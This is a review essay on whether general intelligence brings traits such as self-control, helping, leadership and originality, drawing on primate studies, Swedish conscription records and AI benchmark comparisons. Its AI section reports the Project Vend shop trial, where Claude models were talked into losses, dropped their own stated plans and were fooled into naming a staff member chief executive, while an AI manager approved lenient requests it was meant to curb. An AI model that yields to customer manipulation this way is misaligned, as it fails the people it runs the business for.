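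Observers who expect apes to be clever may report a trick by a chimpanzee but ignore the same trick by a lemur. But the results hardly changed when the researchers left out the great apes, and a species' score correlated at about 0.6 with its performance in laboratory tests. Some of the counts are still very uneven. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* reports that three groups (chimpanzees and bonobos, orangutans, and capuchins) accounted for 96% of the recorded cases of tool use in an earlier count.

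These findings somewhat support Yudkowsky's idea that one mechanism produces many abilities. They are hard to reconcile with the view that the mind consists of specialised parts that evolve independently. But Reader and colleagues can't rule out that the abilities are separate but evolved together, perhaps because a larger brain improves all of them.

### Self-control

In 2014, Evan MacLean and colleagues tested 567 animals from 36 species using two tasks. *The comparative science of "self-control"* describes one in which an animal first learned to reach around the side of an opaque cylinder to get food. The researchers then switched to a transparent cylinder, and an animal failed if it grabbed straight for the visible food and hit the wall. In the other task, an animal got used to finding food in one place, then watched someone move the food and had to search in the new place.

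Species with larger brains did better, and absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success. But Isaksson, Urhan and Brodin (2018), in *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird*, found that great tits passed the cylinder task 80% of the time, almost as often as apes and crows, though their brains are 0.1% of the size of a chimpanzee's. Either great tits are more intelligent than their brain size suggests, or the task doesn't need much intelligence.

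The cylinder task may not measure what people usually mean by self-control. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* distinguishes holding back a movement, which the task requires, from giving up a small reward now for a larger one later. The second is more like the patience that psychologists test in people, and great apes, parrots and members of the crow family stand out for it. Researchers usually consider these animals the most intelligent, so patience may well be linked to intelligence across species. But patience also varies widely within these groups. In one waiting task, African grey parrots did better than macaws, and *Intra- and interspecific variation in self-control capacities of parrots* found that diet couldn't fully explain why.

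A pattern across species can also reverse within a single species. MacLean's team found that primate species with more varied diets had better self-control. But *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* reports that, among pheasants, the birds that did worst on similar tasks had more varied diets.

### Apes and two-year-olds

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. They reasoned that if humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should outperform the apes by about as much on physical problems as on social ones. The table gives the percentage of correct responses on some of the tasks.

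| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Adding quantities | 64 | 69 | 61 |
| Using a noise to find a hidden reward | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a solution that someone demonstrates | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Working out what someone was trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |
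| Pointing to ask for a reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |

Herrmann and colleagues found that the children and chimpanzees they tested did equally well on physical problems, but the children were far better at learning from others. They conclude that humans evolved special skills for taking part in a culture, and that children use these skills to acquire most of their other skills.

The tie on physical problems depends heavily on the stick task, which each participant tried only once. Without it, the children would lead by about 73% to 67%. They did better on all three of the other tasks about causes. Herrmann and colleagues accept that humans might therefore specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. Even so, a six-point lead on physical problems would be much smaller than the 38-point lead on social ones.

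Age also complicates the comparison, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average and had had four times as long to learn as the toddlers. The toddlers' ability to keep up with them could itself be a sign of greater general intelligence.

Humans also designed and ran the tests, so the apes had to learn from a member of another species. Herrmann and colleagues reply that in earlier studies it made no clear difference whether apes dealt with humans or other apes. The test battery may also be poor at detecting differences in intelligence. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (2012), Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer gave the battery to 18 macaques and baboons, which scored much like apes despite their smaller brains. But macaques and baboons are two of the four groups that scored highly in Reader's study, so they may really be almost as clever as apes.

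Herrmann and colleagues cite findings that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical problems but better on social ones. This pattern resembles the double dissociations that neurologists look for in patients. People have bred dogs to live with them for thousands of years, so selection can apparently improve social skill without improving other kinds of thinking to the same degree.

The researchers also recorded how readily each participant approached strange people and objects. The children were shyer than either ape species. Among the apes, bolder individuals did better on physical problems, perhaps because they were more willing to handle the equipment. Boldness differs from courage, but these results don't suggest that the most intelligent species is the boldest.

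### Culture as a rival explanation

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks culture, rather than individual brainpower, explains most of what humans can do. One example in his slides (Henrich, 2016) is the explorers Burke and Wills, who set out to cross Australia in 1860 and died there. They couldn't find water, hunt effectively or make fishing hooks, though any local adolescent could. They also ate a plant containing an enzyme that depletes vitamin B1. Aboriginal people knew how to make the plant safe by grinding, rinsing and heating it.

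This is a hard case for the intelligence-plus-time argument because the explorers had the strongest possible motive to learn, but they lacked time and good feedback. A vitamin deficiency develops slowly, so someone who grows weak after weeks on the wrong food can't easily tell what caused it. A more intelligent explorer might have guessed sooner, but would still have needed to try different ways of preparing the plant while getting weaker.

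*The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) accepts that humans may be cleverer than other animals, but argues that nobody is nearly clever enough to work out alone everything needed to survive in even one habitat. *What makes us smart?* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) extends the argument to invention, claiming that larger, more diverse and better-connected groups innovate faster. If this is right, a fairly bright engineer in a big city may invent more than a brilliant one in an isolated village, because the city engineer has more of other people's ideas to combine. Some of what people call creativity would then depend on a person's surroundings.

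One reply is that culture only helps those who can learn it. Herrmann's apes had grown up in close contact with their human caretakers, yet they copied a demonstrated solution only about a tenth of the time. Other animals do have traditions. Japanese macaques on the island of Koshima have washed sweet potatoes since 1953, according to *Integrating culture into primate conservation*. But Claidière, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate*, note that animal traditions often fail to build up into anything more complex. Richerson and Boyd, two of Henrich's co-authors, also accept that culture built on a capable mind. In *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* (2020), they describe the ape ancestor of humans as already "highly intelligent".

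Among other primates, learning from others goes along with general intelligence, and was one of the behaviours most closely tied to Reader's single factor. Living among others may also make a species better at solving problems alone, since an animal with more chances to learn gains more from a brain that learns well. Sumatran orangutans are more sociable in the wild than Bornean ones. In *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) compared the two in zoos, where they live in similar conditions, and found that the Sumatrans were better at solving problems and more cautious. This is only one pair of species, and they may differ in other ways.

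Intelligence in the broad sense includes the ability to learn from others, so Henrich's evidence doesn't contradict Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, but it is evidence against expecting one very intelligent mind to match a civilisation by thinking alone. Henrich notes that people get much cleverer between the ages of two and a half and 25, while apes don't. He credits culture, but human brains also take longer to mature, and researchers can't ethically raise a child without culture to separate the two effects.

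### Helping others unprompted

In *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, Burkart, Allon and colleagues (2014) tested whether primates would feed one another without being asked. They put food on a sliding board outside the enclosure. By pulling and holding a handle, an animal could bring the food within the others' reach but not its own. The board slid away as soon as the animal let go. In control sessions the board was empty, which showed whether the animals simply liked pulling the handle.

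The researchers tested 24 groups from 15 species, including kindergarten children aged four to seven. In one session, lion tamarins, small monkeys with small brains, delivered the food in almost 99% of trials. Japanese macaques delivered it in only seven of the 140 trials in the last two sessions, and lion-tailed macaques never did. Yet macaques, unlike tamarins, are among the high scorers in Reader's study.

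The best predictor of helping was how much infant care a species gets from animals other than the mother. Brain size alone had a weak negative correlation with helping, which disappeared after controlling for shared care. On AIC, a score for comparing statistical models, the model with brain size was about 20 points worse than the one with shared care, which is a very large gap. The children fitted the same pattern as the other species.

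Shared care could plausibly produce this kind of motive, because infants do better if their helpers look for chances to feed them. Marmosets, close relatives of tamarins, do this routinely. *Marmoset prosociality is intentional* describes adults that hold out food, call the young and wait for them to come and take it. The results suggest that caring evolves where it is useful, and that more intelligence doesn't automatically bring it. However, the test measures only kindness that takes a little time and effort, because the helper gives up no food it could have eaten.

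The evidence also comes from very few independent cases. Apart from humans, all the species in the study that raise their young cooperatively belong to one family of monkeys, as *Proactive prosociality in a cooperatively breeding corvid* points out. Something else about that family might explain their generosity. Results from other animals are mixed. *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids* lists azure-winged magpies, rats and dogs among the animals that have helped others in experiments. The famously clever ravens have not, and neither have meerkats, although they share the care of their young. The evidence that helping doesn't require great intelligence is therefore stronger than the evidence that shared care leads to helping.

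Burkart and colleagues think that caring may have helped make humans intelligent. In their account, our ancestors already had the cleverness of apes when they began to raise children together. The new urge to help then led them to share goals and teach one another, and eventually to develop language. Tamarins share childcare too, but they started without an ape's abilities. The account would explain why humans are both unusually clever and unusually helpful, even though the two traits don't go together in other primates. But the idea is hard to test, because only one lineage of apes began raising children together.

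## Records of who gains power, office and money

Scandinavian records help to show whether intelligence brings power. For decades, Sweden made almost every young man take an intelligence test and talk to a psychologist before military service. Economists have since matched the results with tax, company and election records to see how the country's chief executives and members of parliament scored at 18, before they had any power.

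### A test and an interview at eighteen

The written test covered synonyms, inductive reasoning, technical comprehension and a spatial task about folding metal, and gave each man a mark from 1 to 9. A psychologist then interviewed him for about 25 minutes and marked him on the same scale for how well he would cope with military service and, at worst, with war. According to *The Labor Market Returns to Cognitive and Noncognitive Ability* (Lindqvist and Vestman, 2011), men did well in the interview if they seemed persistent, outgoing, emotionally stable, willing to take responsibility and able to act on their own initiative, but wanting to be a soldier didn't help. The army preferred interviews to questionnaires partly because an intelligent psychopath could work out which answers would get him a command.

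The interview mark therefore covers much of what people mean by agency. It was also meant to predict something close to courage, though Sweden stayed at peace and few of the men had to show it.

The two marks correlated at 0.39, or about 0.50 after correcting for the measurement error that Lindqvist and Vestman estimate in each. When persistence is measured by personality questionnaire, its correlation with intelligence is about 0.04. The difference could arise because the questionnaires miss a substantial link or because the interviews create a false one.

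The psychologists knew each man's test mark and school grades before he walked in. Lindqvist and Vestman estimate that seeing a test mark one point higher raised the interview mark by 0.11 points on average, which alone would produce a correlation of only 0.11 between the two marks. This estimate excludes the effect of seeing the grades and of spending 25 minutes with someone quick and articulate. Persistence may also affect the test mark, since persistent men may try harder on tests.

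The Finnish army instead uses a questionnaire with 218 yes-or-no questions, which doesn't depend on a psychologist's judgment. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, still reports a correlation of 0.41 between the questionnaire and the army's intelligence test. However, he weighted the answers to both to predict later earnings as well as possible, which favours whatever the two have in common. Some real link between intelligence and qualities like initiative seems likely, but these data don't show how strong it is.

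### Wages and unemployment

Lindqvist and Vestman looked up the 2006 wages of about 14,000 men born between 1965 and 1974. Among men with the same interview mark and a similar background, those with a test mark one standard deviation higher earned about 9% more. Among men with the same test mark, those with an interview mark one standard deviation higher earned about 7% more. The interview is less reliable than the test, and correcting for this makes the two effects nearly equal. Among men with the same education, the interview mark matters slightly more than the test mark, because intelligent men earn more partly by going to university.

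The interview mark better predicted who would do badly. About 9% of the men received unemployment benefit during the year. An interview mark one standard deviation higher lowered the predicted chance of this by 2.4 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the test. Men with higher interview marks also found new jobs sooner, while intelligence made no detectable difference to how long men were unemployed. Among men with high interview marks, intelligence didn't affect the risk of being in the lowest-paid tenth.

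Men also gained more from being persistent the cleverer they were, and vice versa, so the question of which quality matters more has no single answer.

How much each trait pays also changes with the economy. *The Rising Return to Noncognitive Skill* (Edin, Fredriksson and colleagues, 2022) found that the wage return to the interview mark roughly doubled in Sweden between 1992 and 2013, while the return to the test mark was fairly stable and fell modestly in the 2000s. *Evolving Returns to Personality* (Izadi and Tuhkuri, 2024) found a similar trend among half a million Finnish men and traced it to extraversion. The return to conscientiousness didn't change. Employers were apparently paying more for outgoing people, so earnings measure what employers want at the time as well as what people can do.

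### Chief executives

Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, used the same Swedish tests to study 1.3 million men, about 26,000 of whom ran companies between 2004 and 2010. The median chief executive of a large company (one with assets above roughly $1.3 billion) had scored higher than 83% of men on the intelligence test and 92% in the interview, equivalent to about 114 and 121 on an IQ scale. He was also taller than 74% of men.

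In a formula for predicting who would become a Swedish chief executive, the interview mark had a weight of 58%, intelligence 31% and height 12%. Patel's guess that height matters more than intelligence for extreme power is therefore wrong for this group, but Patel was thinking of people like Stalin, who are too few to study in this way.

The figures imply that the data included only about 145 large-company chief executives, or one man in 9,000. If corporate success followed a bell curve and these men were at the top of it, they would typically be about 3.9 standard deviations above average. They were only about 0.95 standard deviations above average in intelligence, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25 between intelligence and corporate success. The same calculation gives about 0.36 for the interview. These estimates are rough, partly because many men never want to run a company.

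For every chief executive of a large company, more than 100 men in lower management had a better combination of scores than the median large-company chief executive. Adams and colleagues conclude that the traits may be necessary for reaching the top but are not sufficient. The traits also explain little of the difference in pay. Large-company chief executives earned about 12 times as much as other men, and still earned almost 10 times as much after the researchers allowed for intelligence, interview marks and height.

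Some men become chief executives by inheriting a family firm. These heirs scored about half a standard deviation lower on the intelligence test than chief executives of companies that no family controlled. But founders scored only slightly higher than heirs, even though they had not inherited their positions. Founders may have had some quality that neither score measured, such as a good idea for a business, or they may have been lucky.

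### Politicians

*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) compares politicians with people in other professions. It uses a separate mark for leadership, which psychologists gave only to men who scored at least 5 on the intelligence test, so about the bottom 40% have no leadership mark. The table shows men's average marks out of 9. The figures for men in general cover several election years, and the rest are from 2011.

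| Group | Intelligence | Leadership |
|---|---|---|
| Men in general | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| Municipal councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Chief executives (250 or more employees) | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |

The average member of parliament has an intelligence mark equivalent to an IQ of about 110. The academic economists are more intelligent but have lower leadership marks, much like Patel's physicists, which may be why they don't hold office. That explanation works less well for the doctors, who are much more intelligent than the members of parliament and have almost the same leadership marks. Most of them presumably wanted to be doctors and never sought office.

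Family background explains little of politicians' advantage in intelligence and leadership, at least in Sweden, where the state pays for education and the parties pay for most campaigning. Dal Bó and colleagues compared elected politicians with their own brothers. The politicians' lead over their brothers was 70% as large as their lead over the general population in intelligence, and 78% as large in leadership. Their fathers' incomes were also close to those of the whole population.

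Swedish voters mostly choose between parties, and the parties decide the order in which their candidates get seats. Candidates nearer the top of the list had higher marks for both intelligence and leadership. This supports Patel's view that other people grant power, but it also suggests that they grant it partly for intelligence, or for something that goes with it. Party members watch one another argue and propose policies for years, so they have a good chance to notice who is able. A dictator choosing ministers, by contrast, might prefer people too weak to threaten him.

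### The highest earners

In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) found that among 59,000 Swedish men, average intelligence rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% scored slightly lower than the men just below them. If intelligence had the same modest influence on pay at every level, the average should have kept rising to the top. A University of Amsterdam statement (2023) suggests that luck and social background decide who gets the highest salaries. Linköping University (2023) adds that differences in prestige among top occupations, such as doctor, judge and member of parliament, are also unrelated to intelligence.

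Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö found the opposite among more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway. Intelligence rises most steeply among the highest earners, according to their abstract, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduces in *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024). In Terviö's earlier draft on Finland, men at the 90th percentile of earnings were on average at the 68th percentile for intelligence, and men in the top 1% were at the 80th. He calls the reason for the difference from Sweden a mystery. The results may differ because he counted business income, while the Swedish study used wages.

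The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. In all three countries, the highest earners are on average about one standard deviation more intelligent than ordinary men, so they are bright but mostly not exceptional. The Finnish and Norwegian study also found that some very intelligent men earned very little, while hardly any top earners had the lowest test scores. This scarcity of low scorers is hard to explain by chance. If pay and intelligence were unrelated, about 140 of the roughly 3,500 men in each country's top 1% would come from the lowest 4% on the test.

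High pay is also an imperfect sign of ability. Böhm's *Since You're So Rich, You Must* reports that pay in Swedish finance rose sharply while its workers' intelligence and interview marks did not improve.

### Can a leader be too intelligent?

Followers may not want the most intelligent leader available. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton argued in 1985 that people struggle to understand and identify with a leader who is much cleverer than they are. He calculated that the ideal leader's IQ would be about 18 points, or 1.2 standard deviations, above the group's average.

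John Antonakis, Robert House and Dean Keith Simonton tested whether more intelligent managers are rated as better leaders in *Can super smart leaders suffer from too much of a good thing?* (2017). They gave an intelligence test to 379 middle managers from 30 countries and asked each manager's subordinates and colleagues how the manager led. Ratings rose with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120 and then fell.

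The managers' average IQ was about 111, so relatively few were far enough above 120 to show how steeply the ratings fell. Creativity researchers had the same difficulty with their supposed threshold at 120, although Simonton had predicted the peak in the managers' ratings. The ratings also measured how managers seemed to the people around them, not what their teams achieved. Adams and colleagues found no similar downturn among chief executives, whose pay and company size rose fairly steadily with their scores. This may be because company boards value intelligence that subordinates find off-putting.

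In Simonton's theory, a leader's best level of intelligence depends on the group. A physicist with an IQ of 150 might be too clever to lead a country but well suited to leading a laboratory where the average is 130. The problem in leading the country would be the gap between the physicist and the followers, and becoming more intelligent would make that problem worse unless the physicist also learned to explain things simply.

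### People and nations

Patel borrowed the contrast between nations and individuals from Garett Jones, who estimated with Joel Schneider that one extra IQ point goes with about 1% higher wages for a person but roughly 6% higher income per head for a country. Over 15 points, that comes to 16% higher wages for a person and about 2.4 times the income per head for a country.

The correlation would rise somewhat even if intelligent people did nothing for their neighbours, because luck largely cancels out in an average of millions of people. But averaging wouldn't make each point worth six times as much. Jones thinks the extra value comes from the ways intelligent people benefit others. They save more, which pays for investment, and they cooperate more readily, as groups with high scores did in repeated Prisoner's Dilemma games. They also make fewer mistakes in jobs where one error ruins everybody's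 work, such as assembling a jet engine.

Critics object to both the data and the inference. Many national IQ averages come from a collection by Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen, who often relied on small or unrepresentative samples. They put the average for sub-Saharan Africa below 70, while a 2010 systematic review by Jelte Wicherts, Conor Dolan and Han van der Maas put it at about 82. Economists can avoid this collection by using international school tests. Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann did so and found that the economies of countries with better results had grown considerably faster.

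Better data don't settle whether higher scores make countries richer or wealth raises scores. Rich countries can afford good schools, food and medicine, all of which raise test scores, and average scores rose substantially in many countries during the twentieth century as living standards improved. Jones and Schneider partly addressed this by studying immigrants to the United States, who all work in the same economy. Immigrants from countries with higher average scores earned more, but only by about 1% per point. The rest of the 6% must come from something about the countries themselves, which could be intelligent neighbours, as Jones believes, or honest courts, a good location or a long period of peace. North and South Korea were one country until 1945, and few people would attribute the enormous gap in their incomes mainly to intelligence.

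## Comparisons between AI models

Researchers have given thousands of AI models the same tests, so they can compare the models as a population, much as psychologists compare people and biologists compare species. If agency, originality or honesty followed from intelligence, models with more general ability should have more of it.

### A general factor in AI models

A benchmark is a standard set of problems with a scoring rule. For a factor analysis, researchers make a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then calculate the correlation between every pair of columns. They then look for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that could account for those correlations. A benchmark's loading on a factor is, in the simplest case, the correlation between the benchmark's scores and the factor. If a maths test has a loading of 0.9 and a reading test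 0.8, and the factor is all they share, their scores should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The square of a loading is the share of the variation in a benchmark's scores that the factor accounts for.

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) analyses the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, reading, mathematics and general knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73. One factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores, compared with the 40% to 50% the paper gives for people.

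Some of that difference comes from the tests. Several had more than a thousand questions, which leaves little random error, and none measured spatial ability. The models were also less independent of one another than people are. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed near-duplicates, partly by comparing names. But developers often modify someone else's model and release it under a new name, so one original model's strengths can still be counted many times.

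*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) analysed only 29 models and found three factors: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. The *ADELE technical blog* presents this as conflicting with Ilić and Gignac's single factor. However, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning, so the two results are closer than they look. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

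Models can show a strong general factor and still lack some abilities. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that psychologists use "general intelligence" for the correlations between abilities, not for the number of abilities. If every model were hopeless at comforting the bereaved, the factor could be just as strong, because a weakness that all models share doesn't affect correlations.

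Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median correlation of 0.68 between models' scores on benchmarks from different categories, and 0.79 for benchmarks from the same category. It warns that comparing models released years apart inflates such correlations, because newer models beat older ones at almost everything. Similarly, shoe size would correlate with vocabulary in a group of people aged 4 to 40, because both increase during childhood.

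In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI applied principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, to AI models' benchmark scores. The main component accounted for about half the variation in scores. A second component, which was only borderline significant, separated models that were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, from models that were good at vision and very hard mathematics. A colleague recognised this pattern as a description of Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Claude, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored lowest.

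A similar split appeared in 2026. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's general index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics, but Fable led in software engineering by 167 to 164. These gaps are small, so most of the difference between strong and weak models is still in general ability.

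### Which virtues come with capability

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues asked whether safety benchmarks measure something other than safety. They summarised each chat model's results on ordinary benchmarks in a single capability score, then correlated those scores with the models' results on each safety benchmark.

Models' scores on ordinary benchmarks correlated highly with their scores on many of the other tests, including tests of moral knowledge and of avoiding common misconceptions. The correlation was weaker for a test of how ruthlessly models behave in text-based games. Similarly, in people, understanding emotions correlates with *g*, while kindness is only very weakly related to it.

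A high correlation could mean that capability makes models more honest or more ethical. It could also arise because a model that is good at exam questions will probably be good at exam questions about ethics, whatever it would do in practice. Ren and colleagues worry that companies could present ordinary progress as progress on safety. They add that a low correlation doesn't show that a safety benchmark is good. A test that produced random scores would also have a correlation near zero.

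More capable models could also behave better because their developers have more money. A company that can afford to build a very capable model can also afford more post-training, which is the further training that shapes a model's behaviour once it has learned from its initial mass of text.

### How long a task a model can finish

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the best-known measurements of something like persistence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks several times and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

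GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. The horizon measures difficulty. It doesn't measure how long the model could work alone, since models are often several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Repairing a complicated program counts as a long task if each repair reveals a new fault, but doing a thousand short sums doesn't.

Time horizons have grown so fast that METR has had trouble measuring them. According to Understanding AI, the margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, ran from 5 to 66 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) presents METR's results on a new set of tasks, including much longer ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons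 double roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow about tenfold in a year.

This is strong evidence that persistence and planning have improved along with general ability, but weaker evidence about initiative, because METR chooses the goal and decides what counts as success. The patient EVR also did well when an examiner set the problem. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that most of the tasks don't involve other people or agents, rarely punish mistakes, and leave little room for value judgements because a computer has to score the results.

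Models do less well on everyday work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* cites figures from OpenAI's own researchers showing that by October 2026, agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring the training of other models, but only 25% for writing the software that runs finished models.

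In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam calculates that agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He puts benchmark-based estimates at 33 and 41 times those lengths. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task. Naam accepts that an expert might be up to ten times faster, but that would still leave the benchmark-based estimates three or four times longer than his. Employees may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would make progress look slower than it is.

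### Exploring without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a test the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, comes closer to measuring initiative. It consists of game-like environments without instructions, so a player has to explore to find out how each works and what counts as winning. People could solve all of them. The leading AI models scored under 1%, although the best could already finish software tasks that take people several hours.

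By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3%, according to posts by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

The March result is better evidence than the later one on whether exploration comes with general ability. It showed that a model could be excellent at tasks with instructions and almost unable to do tasks without them. Scores could have risen later because models with more general ability were also better at exploring, or because developers trained them on similar games once the benchmark was famous. The 30-point gap between setups suggests that some of a model's apparent initiative depends on the software around it.

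Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model sets its own goals, because someone puts it in the game and each environment has a goal for it to find.

### AI-run shops

Running a shop takes initiative, judgement and some resistance to persuasion. In early 2025, Anthropic and the evaluation company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers, who were mostly Anthropic employees.

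It lost money. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and the model replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it paid, and employees talked it into many discounts. When an employee questioned a 25% discount for Anthropic staff, who were nearly all of its customers, the model agreed that this was a problem. It announced a plan to end discount codes but was offering them again within days.

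This looks like *akrasia*, acting against one's better judgement. A more mundane explanation is that the model couldn't access the shop's whole history at once and may have lost track of its plan. Anthropic says learning and memory were substantial difficulties in this trial.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that in the second phase, weeks with a loss largely disappeared after the company switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. But Anthropic also gave the model better tools for tracking costs and customers, and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic considers these procedures among the most effective changes. Employees had also begun to tire of asking for deals, so greater intelligence may explain only part of the improvement.

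The newer models were still easy to fool. An employee claimed, without evidence, that his part of the company had voted for a particular name for the shop's AI manager. After more confusion, the model announced that a member of staff was the real chief executive.

Anthropic suspects that many of the mistakes came from training models to be helpful, which led them to do business like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, the weakness was mostly in the models' disposition. They could work out a profitable price but gave in when someone asked for a lower one.

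The AI manager was meant to impose discipline, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same blind spots. Copies of one AI can share a weakness that none of them will correct, which complicates the suggestion that thousands of copies would make a formidable firm because they wouldn't need to persuade one another.

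### Originality in mathematics

The best evidence so far that AI can be original came in November 2026, when Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* (2026) that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

A month earlier, OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.

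Finding a proof that had eluded people for more than 160 years is clearly creative. Some of the work also went against accepted opinion. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams's *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026) refutes two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain basic problems. An internal Anthropic model produced this paper's proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it.

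In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks. In their statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that AI can solve major problems, but describe solving them as a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Mathematicians value a hard problem partly for the ideas they develop while working on it. A proof of several million lines could settle whether a theorem is true without giving anyone a new idea.

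This objection is to the companies' aims and doesn't make the proofs less original. Still, people had chosen the problems on OpenAI's list, and choosing a question worth asking is also creative. AI seems less dominant in that kind of work. According to the Russian technology site iXBT, OpenAI's researchers mostly credited people with the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, though one said an agent had suggested important ideas. Another thought he was better than the models at judging which ideas deserved attention, but wasn't at all sure this would last.

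### Tasks that a computer can check

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A task is verifiable if there is a reliable way to check the answer, as there is for a proof or a program that must pass a test.

METR's November results fit this description. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, even though two of them had the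 highest scores on its general index. Mowshowitz, who follows the proofs closely, still finds AI remarkably bad at writing.

One explanation is that judgement and taste are separate from the ability that produces proofs. Another is that they depend on the same ability but are harder to train. In reinforcement learning, developers let a model attempt a problem many times and strengthen whatever led to success. A computer can check millions of proofs, but nobody can grade millions of essays well, and it may take years to find out whether a new research direction was worthwhile. The second explanation fits the intelligence-plus-time argument, which requires good feedback.

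If models only need better feedback to develop practical wisdom, developers may be able to provide it through panels of experts or another AI that grades the answers. If practical wisdom is separate from intelligence, better graders might only lead models to produce answers that look wise to the graders.

### Why abilities may rise together

Comparisons between models have a serious confounder, which is that developers train for reasoning and agency at the same time. Customers want a model that can solve hard problems and also carry out a week's work, so each new release tends to be better at both. Reasoning and agency would therefore correlate even if neither helped the other, just as speed and friendliness would increase together in dogs bred for both.

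Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, developers have to improve each ability separately. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

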